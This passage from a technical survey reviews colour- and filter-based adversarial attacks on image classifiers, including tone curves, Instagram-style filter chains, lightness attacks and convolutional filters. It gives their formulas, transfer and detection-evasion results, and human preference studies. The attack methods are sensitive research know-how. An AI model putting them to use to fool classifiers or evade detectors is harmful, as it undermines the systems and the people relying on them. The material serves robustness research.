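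These results support a narrow version of Chen and colleagues' claim. On one small type of CIFAR-10 network, recoloured and slightly moved pictures fool a second copy more often than norm-bounded ones at the same $\kappa$. The results don't show that colour attacks transfer better at equal perceived quality, or that the chosen label transfers at all.

### Retraining against the transformations

Chen and colleagues also trained new networks on additional altered pictures and tested these networks on the same 900 adversarial pictures per attack. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and all adversarial pictures are at $\kappa = 30$. PGD is projected gradient descent on the pixels, and the numbers after each method are the limits on the transformation or the pixel change.

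| Training pictures | Untouched test set | Combined attack | Carlini and Wagner, L-infinity | Carlini and Wagner, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.1 | 29.4 | 70.8 | 70.7 |
| Random colour matrices | 78.7 | 30.6 | 63.4 | 70.9 |
| PGDT, 0.25 | 75.6 | 50.9 | 58.1 | 60.0 |
| PGDT, 5 | 77.2 | 52.3 | 58.0 | 59.1 |
| PGD, L-infinity 0.05 | 73.8 | 34.9 | 77.2 | 76.7 |
| PGD, L2 0.2 | 77.3 | 26.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 |
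| PGDT, 0.25, and PGD, L-infinity 0.05 | 74.0 | 48.2 | 74.2 | 72.8 |

Training on PGDT pictures raises accuracy on the transformed pictures by more than 20 points, but only to about 50%. Training with a radius twenty times larger adds almost nothing. Training against L-infinity changes raises accuracy on both kinds of norm-bounded picture to about 77%. Chen and colleagues conclude that their attack is much harder to defend against. But as with transfer, the transformed pictures have probably changed far more than the norm-bounded ones, and some may have changed too much for any training to help.

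At $\kappa = 0$, where the quality is high, the difference largely disappears. The network trained on PGDT pictures with the smaller radius classified 79.7% of the transformed pictures correctly, which is about as good as the best results on norm-bounded pictures. The network with ordinary training classified 68.6% correctly.

All these adversarial pictures were made to fool the original network, so the experiment measures whether old pictures still fool a retrained network, not whether a new attack on it would succeed. A new white-box attack would probably lower every figure in the table, and might lower some much more than others. Later studies of training against colour attacks test this more strictly.

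Training with random colour changes barely helped, but Chen and colleagues tried only a narrow version. They drew each entry of a matrix from between 0 and 0.25 and added the matrix to the identity. Because no entry could be negative, the changes could only brighten a picture and could not weaken one colour relative to the others by subtraction. A mid-grey pixel gained 0.31 on average. Hosseini and Poovendran's random hue and saturation shifts had helped much more, so random colours can be useful in training when they cover the range of changes an attacker can make.

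At $\kappa = 0$, the network with ordinary training correctly classified only 25.2% of pictures that were rotated by 90 degrees and then attacked. Training on rotated PGDT pictures raised this to 71.4%. Rotation alone may cause most of the errors under ordinary training, because the original network learned without any altered copies of its training pictures and ordinary retraining added no rotated ones. Chen and colleagues don't report accuracy on rotated pictures without an attack, so the share of errors due to colour is unknown.

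They finally conclude that a network robust to every kind of attack is hard to train, because no mixture of training pictures gave the best result on any test. The mixture in the last row of the table comes within 5 points of the best specialist in each column, but adding rotated PGDT pictures to it gave 45.0% on the transformed pictures at $\kappa = 30$ and 54.8% on the rotated ones, about 7 and 17 points below the best. Every network trained for ten passes on the same number of pictures, so a mixture contained fewer examples of each attack. Training longer on more pictures might have closed part of the difference.

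## Photo-editing filters as attacks, 2020–2026

People see filtered photographs every day, so an attack made with photo-editing tools can pass for ordinary editing. Some filters cause errors even without an attacker. *Recognizing Instagram Filtered Images with Feature De-stylization* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) applied 20 Instagram filters to ImageNet photographs and tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on the results. Its accuracy fell from 76.1% to an average of 67.2%. The filter Toaster lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points, Gotham, which removes the colour, by 21, and even 1977, which alters colours only slightly, by 5. A filter attack tunes such settings against a network, so its contribution is the accuracy lost beyond what untuned filters already cause.

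### A tone curve made of straight pieces

A tone curve maps each value of a colour channel to a new one. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) used tone curves in an attack called ACE, described in *Adversarial Color Enhancement*. They later rebuilt it as Adversarial Color Filter (AdvCF), finalised in 2022.

Both attacks divide the range of pixel values, from 0 to 1, into $K$ equal pieces and make the curve a straight line within each. One parameter $\theta_k$ per piece sets how steeply the curve rises there. A value $x$ in piece $k$ becomes

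$$F_\theta(x) = \frac{\theta_1 + \dots + \theta_{k-1} + \big(Kx - (k-1)\big)\,\theta_k}{\theta_1 + \dots + \theta_K}$$

The numerator adds up the pieces below $x$ and the part of $x$'s own piece that lies below it. The denominator makes the curve end at 1. (ACE instead requires the parameters to add up to 1, which has the same effect.) If all the parameters are equal, the picture doesn't change.

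Take $K = 4$ and the parameters (1, 2, 1, 1)/4, which add up to 5/4. The value 0.4 lies in the second piece, which runs from 0.25 to 0.5, and has covered $4 \times 0.4 - 1 = 0.6$ of it. Therefore

$$F_\theta(0.4) = \frac{1/4 + 0.6 \times 2/4}{5/4} = \frac{0.55}{1.25} = 0.44$$

The larger second parameter increases the contrast between 0.25 and 0.5, where the curve now climbs from 0.2 to 0.6. The other three pieces become flatter. A dark value of 0.2 falls to 0.16, and a light value of 0.8 rises to 0.84.

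AdvCF adjusts red, green and blue independently, with one curve per channel. With the usual $K = 64$, it has 192 parameters, as many as Chen and colleagues' 16 colour matrices, but it is less flexible because it can't mix one channel into another and always leaves the values 0 and 1 unchanged. Pure red, (1, 0, 0), therefore remains pure red, whereas a hue shift could turn it green. Values between 0 and 1 can change. Applying the curve above to the red channel alone turns a grey of (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) into a faintly reddish (0.44, 0.4, 0.4).

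### ACE's penalty and AdvCF's bound

ACE limits the change with a penalty. It minimises

$$f_u\big(F_\theta(x)\big) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left(\theta_i - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)^2$$

where $f_u$ is the untargeted Carlini and Wagner loss. Zhao and colleagues settled on $\lambda = 5$ and allow up to 500 gradient steps. They show that the colours can become unrealistic with $\lambda = 0$ and that a large $\lambda$ holds the attack back.

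The penalty is only loosely related to what a viewer sees, because it ignores the order of the parameters. If half of 64 parameters are 0 and the other half are 2/64, the penalty is $5 \times 64 \times (1/64)^2 = 0.08$ in any order, which is tiny compared with a loss measured in whole logits. When the two values alternate, the curve is a fine staircase that never moves a pixel by more than 4 grey levels out of 255, but when all the zeros come first, every pixel darker than mid-grey turns black.

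The penalty also weakens as the number of pieces, $K$, grows. For the curve that blackens the darker half, the penalty is $5 \times 4 \times (1/4)^2 = 1.25$ with $K = 4$, which is 16 times the penalty with $K = 64$. Zhao and colleagues found that ACE succeeds slightly more often with more pieces, but part of that gain may come from the looser constraint.

AdvCF replaces the penalty with a parameter bound that scales with $K$. Every parameter must lie between $1/K$ and $\epsilon/K$. The algorithm runs as follows:

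1. Set every parameter to $1/K$, so that the first picture equals the original.
2. Run the current picture through the network and compute the gradient $g$ of the untargeted Carlini and Wagner loss with respect to the parameters.
3. Take a step of length $\alpha$ against the gradient: $\theta \to \theta - \alpha\, g / \|g\|_2$.
4. Clip each parameter to the range from $1/K$ to $\epsilon/K$.
5. Apply the new curve to the original picture, so that successive curves don't pile up.
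6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for $T$ rounds, and return a picture that the network mislabels.

No parameter can fall below its starting value, but the attack can flatten one piece of the curve by raising the parameters of the other pieces, because the formula divides by the sum of the parameters. With $K = 64$, $\epsilon = 16$ and $\alpha = 1$, each parameter has a range of 0.23, and a step spread evenly over 192 parameters moves each by 0.07, almost a third of that range.

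A short calculation converts the bound into a limit on pixel changes. To darken a value $p$ as much as possible, the attack gives every piece below $p$ the smallest parameter and every piece above it the largest. The result is

$$F_\theta(p) = \frac{p}{p + \epsilon(1 - p)}$$

The drop from $p$ to $F_\theta(p)$ is greatest at $p = \sqrt{\epsilon}/(1 + \sqrt{\epsilon})$, where it equals $(\sqrt{\epsilon} - 1)/(\sqrt{\epsilon} + 1)$. Brightening can raise $p$ by at most the same amount.

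| Bound ε | Largest possible change of a pixel value | In grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 44 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 85 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 122 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 153 |

At the usual bound of 16, the attack can darken a value of 0.8 to 0.2, a change 19 times the limit of 8/255 common in norm-bounded attacks. The number of pieces, $K$, hardly affects these figures, so tests with different $K$ compare finer and coarser curves under the same limit. ACE's penalty did not allow this comparison. Zhao and colleagues argue that the bound need not be tight, because the curve changes equal values by the same amount, however large the change.

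### Success by number of pieces and method of search

Zhao and colleagues tested both attacks on the same 1,000 photographs with ImageNet labels. The table gives white-box success rates in per cent, with $K = 64$ and, for AdvCF, $\epsilon = 16$.

| Attacked network | ACE | AdvCF |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 98.3 | 96.8 |
| VGG19 | 98.5 | 95.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 98.4 | 94.9 |
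| Inception-v3 | 93.2 | 88.7 |

AdvCF took 100 steps, compared with up to 500 for ACE, so its lower success rates don't show that the bound is worse than the penalty. Both attacks did better on networks that recognise scenes, with at least 98% success on each. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these networks are less confident even before an attack because different scenes share many elements. Their true-class margins may therefore start out smaller.

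How ACE and AdvCF rank against earlier colour attacks depends on the settings. On Inception-v3, Zhao and colleagues found that ACE had a higher success rate than cAdv (91.8%) and ReColorAdv (79.3%, or 89.2% with a looser limit). In the later comparison, they first tuned the attacks to fool other networks about equally often, and cAdv (93.0%) and ReColorAdv (90.0%) both did better than AdvCF. ColorFool, with 500 random trials, reached 60.2%.

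AdvCF succeeds more often with more pieces and a looser bound. Reducing the number of pieces, $K$, from 64 to 8 cuts the running time by a quarter and lowers the success rate on Inception-v3 by 15%, to roughly three quarters of the images. With eight pieces, each covers 32 grey levels, so two groups of pixels whose values differ by only 10 levels usually move together, even if moving them apart would reduce the loss faster. Chen and colleagues' colour matrices had also worked better with more segments, for a similar reason.

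Zhao and colleagues also drew the curve's parameters at random to test how much the gradient helps. Random search did much worse, even with ten times as many trials. Its performance fell as $K$ grew, while the gradient attack's improved. They attribute this to the exponential growth in the number of possible curves.

The second reason is that random curves with many pieces barely change the picture. The curve's height at mid-grey is the sum of the lower half of the parameters divided by the sum of all of them, and with many independent draws the two halves nearly balance. For parameters drawn evenly between 0 and 1, as in the ACE test, the standard deviation of that height is about $0.29/\sqrt{K}$, which is 26 grey levels for $K = 8$ and 9 for $K = 64$. In the AdvCF test, mid-grey can move by up to 112 levels within the bound of 16, but a random draw typically moves it by about 8.

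The way the random search drew filters therefore produced mostly weak ones, which is partly why it failed. A fairer version would choose a few points at random and join them with a smooth curve. The comparison also covers only the attacked network, so it doesn't show whether random search helps attacks transfer to other networks, as Shamsabadi and colleagues had suggested for ColorFool.

### Steering the curve towards an Instagram style

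A successful curve may still look odd, so Zhao and colleagues added a version that aims for a popular style. They first apply an Instagram filter to the photograph to get a model picture $x_{\text{enh}}$. The attack then minimises

$$f_u\big(F_\theta(x)\big) + \lambda\, \|F_\theta(x) - x_{\text{enh}}\|_2^2, \qquad \lambda = 0.0001$$

It starts from the original photograph, and the finished change is still a tone curve that anyone could enter in a photo editor. Zhao and colleagues report the classifier's accuracy for two styles:

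| Pictures | Nashville | Toaster |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| Plain filter | 86.2% | 87.8% |
| AdvCF guided by the filter | 8.7% | 8.5% |

The plain filters lower accuracy by 7 to 9 points and the tuned curves by about 86, so nearly all of the larger drop comes from the tuning. Toaster is much milder here than in the test by Wu and colleagues, where it lowered accuracy by 29 points. The two groups used different photographs and probably different imitations of the filter, so filters with the same name can differ in strength between studies.

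The style term is weak. If a 299 by 299 picture has a root-mean-square difference of 25 grey levels from the picture it imitates, the term adds only about 0.26 to the objective, so the attack can lose much of the style to gain a fraction of a logit. A tone curve also can't reproduce effects that depend on position, such as the dark borders that some Instagram filters add.

The guided curves were much less effective against NIMA, the network that predicts how highly people would rate a photograph. The attacks aimed to lower the scores of well-rated photographs to 5 or below. Out of 1,000 photographs, the Nashville version succeeded on 25.6% and the Toaster version on 39.3%. Two pixel attacks succeeded on all of them, even when they could change each value by only one grey level. Zhao and colleagues infer that NIMA has learned to judge even colour changes reliably. That is plausible for a network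 trained on ratings of photographs, but the curves also had to stay close to an attractive style, which must have made the task harder.

This resistance doesn't extend to every task. Against networks that assign an object class to each pixel, the unguided curve reduced the overlap between predicted and true regions to 28–45% of its original level.

### FilterFool and a margin between groups of classes

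In all these success rates, a switch from one dog breed to another counts as a full success. FilterFool, which Shamsabadi and colleagues published in 2020, is designed to change the label to a class in a different group. They divide the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 11 groups, such as dogs (130 classes), birds (59) and vehicles (68).

FilterFool also differs from ACE in its filter. It trains a small convolutional network to imitate a chosen enhancement filter while misleading the classifier. The choices are two ways of sharpening details, a logarithmic curve that brightens dark areas, and gamma correction, which raises every pixel value to a fixed power. Let $\delta_e$ be the change that the real filter makes to the picture and $\delta$ the change that the network makes. The training minimises

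$$\|\delta - \delta_e\|^2 + 0.01\,\big(1 - \text{SSIM}(\delta, \delta_e)\big) + L_{\text{sem}}$$

The first two terms make the network's change resemble the filter's. The third, the semantic loss, works on the classifier's logits. For a picture whose original label belongs to the group $G$, it is

$$L_{\text{sem}} = \sum_{i \in G} \max(Z_i, 0) \;-\; \max_{i \notin G} Z_i$$

It lowers every positive logit in the group and raises the highest logit outside it. The corresponding margin between groups is

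$$M_G = \max_{i \in G} Z_i - \max_{i \notin G} Z_i$$

$M_G$ is positive when the predicted label belongs to the original group. The sum in $L_{\text{sem}}$ is at least as large as the highest logit in the group, so $L_{\text{sem}} \ge M_G$. A negative loss therefore guarantees that the predicted label is no longer in the group.

Suppose the true class is "terrier", and an attack leaves logits of 2 for terrier, 7 for spaniel and 6 for fox, which belongs to the group of other mammals. The true-class margin is 2 − 7 = −5, which usually counts as a clear success. The group margin is 7 − 6 = +1, because the classifier still predicts a dog. If the logits become 4, 5 and 7, the group margin is −2 and the classifier no longer predicts a dog. The semantic loss is still 4 + 5 − 7 = 2, so it continues to push both breeds' logits down.

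If every class forms its own group, $G$ contains only $y$ and the loss becomes $\max(Z_y, 0) - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i$. When $Z_y$ is positive, this equals the difference inside the untargeted Carlini and Wagner loss. Shamsabadi and colleagues use this loss in FilterFool-c, a comparison version. It has no floor at $-\kappa$, so a large lead for the wrong class does not make it flat.

The semantic loss isn't a true margin, however. Adding 1 to every logit changes neither the label nor $M_G$, but for a dog picture on which all 130 dog logits are positive, it raises $L_{\text{sem}}$ by 129. The loss therefore weights large groups more heavily than small ones and depends on where a network sets the zero of its logits.

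Success rates against ResNet-50 on 3,000 ImageNet photographs depend on the choice of loss. An attack counts as a categorical success if it changes the label at all, and as a semantic success if the new label belongs to a different group.

| Attack | Categorical success | Semantic success |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 35.8% |
| Basic Iterative Method | 100% | 40.5% |
| Hue and saturation shifts | 89.0% | 40.6% |
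| ColorFool | 91.7% | 40.0% |
| EdgeFool | 98.1% | 37.4% |
| Repeated gradient steps towards the least likely class | 100% | 96.9% |
| FilterFool, gamma correction | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| FilterFool, other three filters | 100% | 100% |

More than half of the wrong labels from ordinary untargeted attacks stay within the original group. Targeting the least likely class almost closes the gap without any grouping, because that class usually belongs to another group. FilterFool's advantage appears further down the ranking. When FilterFool used detail sharpening, the true class was among ResNet-50's top five for only 2.6% of pictures and outside the top hundred for 73%. With FilterFool-c, it was in the top five for 81.4%.

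Little of FilterFool's success comes from the filters themselves. The plain logarithmic filter fools ResNet-50 on 6% of the photographs, and the stronger of the two sharpening methods does so on 51%. FilterFool's pictures are nearly identical to the plainly filtered ones, with an average SSIM of 0.97 to 0.99. Thirty-three observers viewed pairs for seven seconds each and reported no difference in 83% of their answers. In the logarithmic version, a faint pattern on top of the filter therefore causes almost all the misclassifications. FilterFool's convolutional network can change two pixels of the same colour differently, which a tone curve cannot do, so this version is closer to a pixel attack on a filtered photograph than to a colour transformation.

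### Chains of ready-made filters without gradients

Baia, Di Bari and Poggioni (2021), in *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach*, use filters much as a person with a phone would. They imitate five popular Instagram filters (Clarendon, Juno, Reyes, Gingham and Lark) and apply several in a row. Each filter has an intensity $\alpha$, which controls the effect itself, and a strength $s$, which blends the filtered picture $x^*$ with the original $x$:

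$$(1 - s)\,x + s\,x^*$$

A chain of three filters allows 125 sequences and has six adjustable numbers, $\alpha$ and $s$ for each filter. Two nested searches set the sequence and these numbers. The outer search is a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of chains. It makes new chains by cutting two existing ones at a point and joining the pieces, which keep their tuned settings, and it sometimes swaps one filter for another. The inner search then tunes $\alpha$ and $s$. Baia and colleagues tried a second genetic algorithm, an evolution strategy and a random search for this inner step.

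After each round, the program pools parents and offspring and keeps the better half, judging success rate and detection rate separately. A chain with 60% success and 4% detection ranks above one with 55% and 8% because it has both a higher success rate and a lower detection rate. A chain with 70% success and 10% detection succeeds more often than the first but is also detected more often, so neither ranks above the other and the program can keep both.

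The detector is feature squeezing, which compares the classifier's output for a picture with its output for a smoothed or coarsened copy and raises an alarm if they differ too much. When a wrong label leads by a small margin, squeezing can easily restore the right one and trigger the alarm. Selecting for a low detection rate should therefore favour chains whose wrong labels are stable, and so indirectly favour larger margins, although no step of the search measures a logit margin. Baia and colleagues report detection rates below 5% on their test pictures.

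The search needs neither gradients nor the network's weights. It is also universal, meaning that one chain of filters with fixed settings has to work on almost every picture, whereas ACE and AdvCF fit a new curve to each. The chain must therefore rely on weaknesses that many photographs share, as the plain Instagram filters do. Once the search has ended, attacking another picture only requires applying the filters.

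### Changing lightness alone

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2022) objected that tone curves on separate colour channels can produce a purple river or a green sky. Their attack, *ALA*, applies a single curve to the lightness channel of Lab and leaves both colour channels unchanged, whereas ColorFool and cAdv had changed the colour channels and left lightness alone. Laidlaw and Feizi had already shown, using a greyscale network, that small changes in grey tones can be enough to fool a classifier. Zhao and colleagues found that converting pictures to greyscale weakens colour attacks more than pixel attacks. A lightness attack should remain almost as effective after that conversion.

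The attack succeeded about 10% less often than other white-box unrestricted attacks when its curve always rose. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the rule that lighter pixels must stay lighter, and they drop the rule by allowing negative parameters. With four pieces and the parameters (2, −1, 2, 1)/4, a lightness of 0.25 becomes 0.5 and a lightness of 0.5 becomes 0.25, so the lighter pixel becomes the darker one. The attack also starts from random parameters, so its first image differs from the original.

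These freedoms raise the success rate but make the pictures look unnatural, so two restraints follow. The new lightness must stay within the range of the original picture, which prevents areas from turning fully white or black. A second term is meant to keep parameters away from zero, because a flat piece of the curve gives many pixels the same lightness. The complete objective, for the classifier's loss $L$ on the true class, is

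$$\max_\theta \left( L - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} |\theta_k| \right)$$

As printed, the second term has the opposite effect to the one Huang and colleagues describe, because maximising the expression favours parameters near zero. The term would have the intended effect if the attack instead minimised a loss that included it with the same sign.

Huang and colleagues justify the looser curve on the grounds that real scenes can have complex lighting, which people readily accept. This argument covers only part of what the curve does, because a lamp brightens one side of a room, while the curve changes all pixels of a given lightness, wherever they are. When the curve swaps light and dark tones within one face, the result looks more like a photographic negative than the effect of a new light source. Finding out whether people notice requires human viewers, but programs computed the three quality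 scores in Huang and colleagues' main comparison.

### A convolutional filter added to the picture

The word "filter" also has an older meaning in image processing: a small grid of weights that computes a new value for each pixel from the pixel and its neighbours. Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, published in May 2026, attack classifiers with filters of this kind. They convolve the picture $x$ with a grid of weights $k$, which means sliding the grid over every position, and add the output to the picture. To find the weights, they minimise

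$$-\sum_{x} \ell\big(x + x * k,\; y\big) + \lambda \|k\|_2^2$$

over a set of training pictures, where $\ell$ is the classifier's loss and $y$ its original label for each picture. One 3 × 3 grid per colour channel has 27 weights in all, and the same weights serve for every picture. The attacker needs the network's gradients to find them, but afterwards a single pass over any new picture is enough.

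Warnecke and Rieck's filter responds mainly to differences between neighbouring pixels, whereas a tone curve changes each pixel independently. They scale the weights so that the largest has an absolute value of 1. In the filter they found for one colour channel on ResNet-50, the centre has a weight of −1, its four direct neighbours have weights of 0.80 or 0.81, and the four corners have weights between −0.51 and −0.54.

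The nine weights add up to only 0.10, so the filter changes an evenly coloured area very little. In a fine checkerboard pattern, the contributions of all nine weights have the same sign, and their sizes add up to 6.32. The filter is therefore about 63 times as sensitive to the finest texture as to an even colour. Colour attacks, by contrast, recolour even areas and leave texture mostly unchanged.

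Warnecke and Rieck control the strength through the penalty on the weights and measure it by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic form of the L2 distance. They try many values of $\lambda$ and pick filters with a PSNR near 20, rather than setting a hard limit. A PSNR of 20 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 25 grey levels. Because its strength is measured by a form of L2 distance, the attack belongs with the norm-based ones, even though it has few parameters. ACE's average L2 distance of 40.6, on pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 20 grey levels, so the two kinds of filter change pixels by similar amounts but spread the change differently.

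Warnecke and Rieck report success rates of 30% to 80% for 3 × 3 filters in their abstract, but 45% to 94% in their introduction. A filter trained on only 100 pictures fooled VGG-13 on 56% of 5,000 test photographs. An ordinary edge-detection filter, subtracted from the picture without any training, had a 27% success rate, but random noise of the same strength did better on VGG-13 and equally well on ResNet-50. The shape of an edge filter evidently contributes little without tuning.

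The wrong labels were often the same. With a weaker filter of 5 × 5 weights (a ratio of 30), 39% of the successful attacks on ResNet-50 produced the label "window screen". With a stronger one, the most common label was "swing", at 20%. A window screen is a fine mesh, and a filter that amplifies fine alternating texture plausibly gives many pictures a slight mesh-like texture that the network associates with that class. A learned cue is a more convincing explanation here than it was for cAdv's bluish tench, because one fixed filter pushed thousands of different pictures towards the same class, which nobody had chosen as the target.

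### What the attacks reveal about their margins

All the experiments with these six attacks are untargeted, and success in them means a change of label or group.

| Attack | Aim | Confidence level κ | Main results reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, 2020 | untargeted | part of the loss, no value given | success rate |
| AdvCF, 2022 | untargeted | part of the loss, no value given | success rate |
| FilterFool, 2020 | untargeted, away from a group | none, the loss has no floor | categorical and semantic success, rank of the true class |
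| Filter chains, 2021 | untargeted | none, the search uses no logit loss | success and detection rates |
| ALA, 2022 | untargeted | none in the stated objective | success rate, quality scores |
| Convolutional filter, 2026 | untargeted, with an untested targeted formula | none | success rate, PSNR |

Zhao and colleagues state $\kappa = 40$, a target lead of 40 logits, for the Carlini and Wagner attack they compare with ACE, but they do not state the value for ACE itself. This matters for the comparison because a wider margin may help transfer. ACE's penalty keeps pulling the curve back once the loss is flat, so its finished margins probably lie near $\kappa$, whatever it was. AdvCF has no such pull, and its large steps may carry a picture some way past the point where the label changes.

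FilterFool offers the best indirect evidence of a wide margin. Its program stops only when the label has changed and the image is close enough to the filtered one, or after 3,000 rounds. Until then, the semantic loss keeps widening the margin. Shamsabadi and colleagues plot the logits for only one example and give no averages, but their JPEG compression tests on ResNet-50 are informative. The table gives the success rate after compression at three quality settings.

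| Attack | No compression | Quality 100 | Quality 75 | Quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeFool | 98.1% | 69.1% | 51.9% | 51.2% |
| FilterFool, detail sharpening as in EdgeFool | 100% | 99.0% | 62.1% | 54.1% |
| FilterFool, logarithmic filter | 100% | 96.5% | 36.3% | 33.0% |
| FilterFool, gamma correction | 99.9% | 96.0% | 43.6% | 41.8% |
| ColorFool | 91.7% | 61.4% | 60.6% | 60.7% |

EdgeFool and FilterFool sharpen details by the same formula and differ mainly in their loss functions and in how they train the network. The lightest compression undoes nearly a third of EdgeFool's successes but only 1% of FilterFool's, as one would expect if the classifier scored FilterFool's wrong labels above the alternatives by a much larger margin.

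At a compression quality of 75, the logarithmic and gamma versions of FilterFool lose their lead and fall well below ColorFool, whose success rate hardly changes. Those two versions depend on a faint pattern, which stronger compression removes along with other fine detail.

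## Transfer to unseen models and human judgement of the images, 2020–2026

An attacker who can't inspect a classifier has to make the image on a substitute network and hope that it also fools the target. Stronger colour changes tend to transfer better, but viewers are also more likely to notice them, so a transfer rate means little unless one also knows how the images look. Zhao and colleagues therefore tuned several attacks until they transferred about equally well, then asked people which images they preferred.

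### Colour attacks tuned to equal transfer

They first ran AdvCF, their tone-curve attack, at its usual strength against Inception-v3 on 1,000 photographs. They then adjusted the limits on the other attacks until their pictures fooled four other networks about as often as AdvCF's did. This raised ReColorAdv's colour limit to 0.18, three times its original value. The table gives success rates in per cent.

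| Attack | Inception-v3 (attacked) | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | VGG19 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack, L-infinity limit | 100.0 | 30.1 | 34.5 | 36.7 | 33.2 |
| Pixel attack, L2 limit | 100.0 | 25.9 | 34.8 | 36.4 | 34.6 |
| cAdv | 93.0 | 58.6 | 31.2 | 30.2 | 34.2 |
| ReColorAdv | 90.0 | 56.5 | 36.8 | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| ColorFool | 60.2 | 69.6 | 41.6 | 27.2 | 29.3 |
| AdvCF | 88.7 | 62.1 | 35.8 | 29.7 | 30.3 |

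On the last three networks, every attack averages between 32% and 35%, so the tuning worked. But the colour attacks fool AlexNet about twice as often as the pixel attacks do. ColorFool fooled AlexNet more often than it fooled Inception-v3, the network it had chosen the colours for, so at least 9% of its images must have fooled AlexNet but not Inception-v3. Strong recolouring evidently makes a weak network misclassify images whether or not the colours were fitted to a classifier.

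Results for AdvCF with other attacked networks support the same conclusion. Its pictures fooled AlexNet in 62% to 71% of cases and Inception-v3 in only 16% to 17%, whichever of the other networks Zhao and colleagues had attacked. The rate depends much more on the network classifying the picture than on the one attacked to make it. Part of the transfer reported in these tables may therefore be a general weakness to altered colours. Applying each photograph's tone curve to a different photograph would show how large that part is.

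### Which picture people would rather share

For the human test, Zhao and colleagues took the 222 photographs on which all four colour attacks had fooled at least one unseen network. Online workers saw the original with two attacked versions below it and chose the version they would find more acceptable to share on social media. The researchers used control questions to identify the ten most reliable workers for each photograph, 262 people in all. The table gives the winner of each pairing and its share of the choices.

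| Preferred attack | Other attack | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| cAdv | ColorFool | 74.0% |
| ReColorAdv | ColorFool | 69.7% |
| cAdv | AdvCF | 68.0% |
| ReColorAdv | AdvCF | 67.1% |
| AdvCF | ColorFool | 60.1% |
| cAdv | ReColorAdv | 55.7% |

People preferred both ReColorAdv and cAdv to AdvCF, and AdvCF to ColorFool. The order of the top two is less certain. Ten people judging the same photograph will often agree, so the precision of these results depends more on the number of photographs (222) than on the number of answers (roughly 2,220). If each photograph gave only one independent answer, the standard error would be 3.4 percentage points, and cAdv's 55.7% would be within two standard errors of an even split. AdvCF's 60.1% against ColorFool would be three standard errors away.

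Zhao and colleagues attribute ReColorAdv's popularity to its limiting colour more tightly than lightness, which makes its images look slightly faded. Whether people preferred cAdv or AdvCF depended on the photograph. cAdv leaves local patches of odd colour, while AdvCF changes colours across the whole image, which looks fine on some subjects and wrong on others.

Zhao and colleagues showed workers the original image, which probably affected the result because it favours attacks whose pictures stay close to it. Yet the team justifies large colour changes by arguing that viewers seldom have the original for comparison. The workers also had to pick one of the two versions, so a winning picture may still have looked bad.

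### Colours borrowed from real photographs

In 2022, *Natural Color Fool* introduced an attack of the same name, built to transfer. It permits large changes but takes the new colours from real photographs:

1. A segmentation network divides the photograph into regions and names what each one shows, such as a car or a mountain.
2. For each kind of region, the program draws a colour distribution at random from a library. The library has 20 distributions for each of 150 classes, all from ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes.
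3. The program mixes these distributions in proportion to the area of each region. If mountains fill 60% of the photograph, their colours make up 60% of the mixture.
4. It recolours the photograph so that the overall colours match the mixture.
5. It does this for 50 random mixtures and keeps the one that fools the attacked network best.
6. It refines the recolouring with 15 gradient steps.
7. It repeats steps 2 to 6 ten times and returns the best picture.

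The recolouring in step 4 works in Lab. Let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean colour of the photograph and the covariance of its three channels, and let $\mu_H$ and $\Sigma_H$ be the same quantities for the mixture. Each pixel $p$ becomes

$$p' = T(p - \mu) + \mu_H, \qquad T \Sigma T^\top = \Sigma_H$$

where $T$ is a 3 × 3 matrix. Many matrices satisfy the second equation, and the program uses the one that moves the colours least on average:

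$$T = \Sigma^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma^{1/2}\, \Sigma_H\, \Sigma^{1/2}\right)^{1/2} \Sigma^{-1/2}$$

With a single channel, $T$ is the ratio of the two standard deviations. Suppose the photograph's lightness has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20, and the mixture's has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Then $T$ is 0.5, and a pixel with a lightness of 80 becomes $0.5 \times 20 + 50 = 60$. The gradient steps can then change each entry of $T$ by at most 0.2.

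The formula applies the same matrix and mean to every pixel, so the segmentation determines which colours enter the mixture but not where they go. The sky, for example, may not receive the colours drawn for it. The transformation has the same form as the single colour matrix Chen and colleagues used in 2020, except that it acts on Lab values and its starting point comes from real photographs.

At every stage, the program tries to maximize $\max_{j \neq y} Z_j - Z_y$, which is the true-class margin with its sign reversed. This is the untargeted Carlini and Wagner loss without the floor at $-\kappa$. Unlike ColorFool, which stops at the first wrong label, this attack uses all its trials to widen the wrong class's lead. *Natural Color Fool* reports no logits, so the size of that lead is unknown.

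### How far Natural Color Fool transfers

The success rates below are for attack images generated using ResNet-18. The last three networks are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compare the patches with each other. The first row gives each network's errors on unaltered photographs, because the success rates in the other rows include those errors.

| Attack | VGG19 | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | ViT-S | XCiT-N12 | DeiT-S |
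|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4 | 19.2 | 7.5 | 13.3 | 13.7 | 5.8 |
| Hue and saturation shifts | 46.9 | 31.3 | 37.0 | 44.5 | 37.4 | 22.2 |
| ReColorAdv | 39.9 | 38.2 | 38.1 | 21.4 | 36.7 | 17.3 |
| cAdv | 40.8 | 41.6 | 41.2 | 34.4 | 44.9 | 30.4 |
| ColorFool | 27.8 | 28.1 | 22.9 | 35.5 | 22.3 | 9.2 |
| ACE | 26.0 | 27.6 | 18.3 | 21.6 | 22.4 | 9.1 |
| Natural Color Fool | 72.1 | 48.3 | 66.7 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 32.8 |

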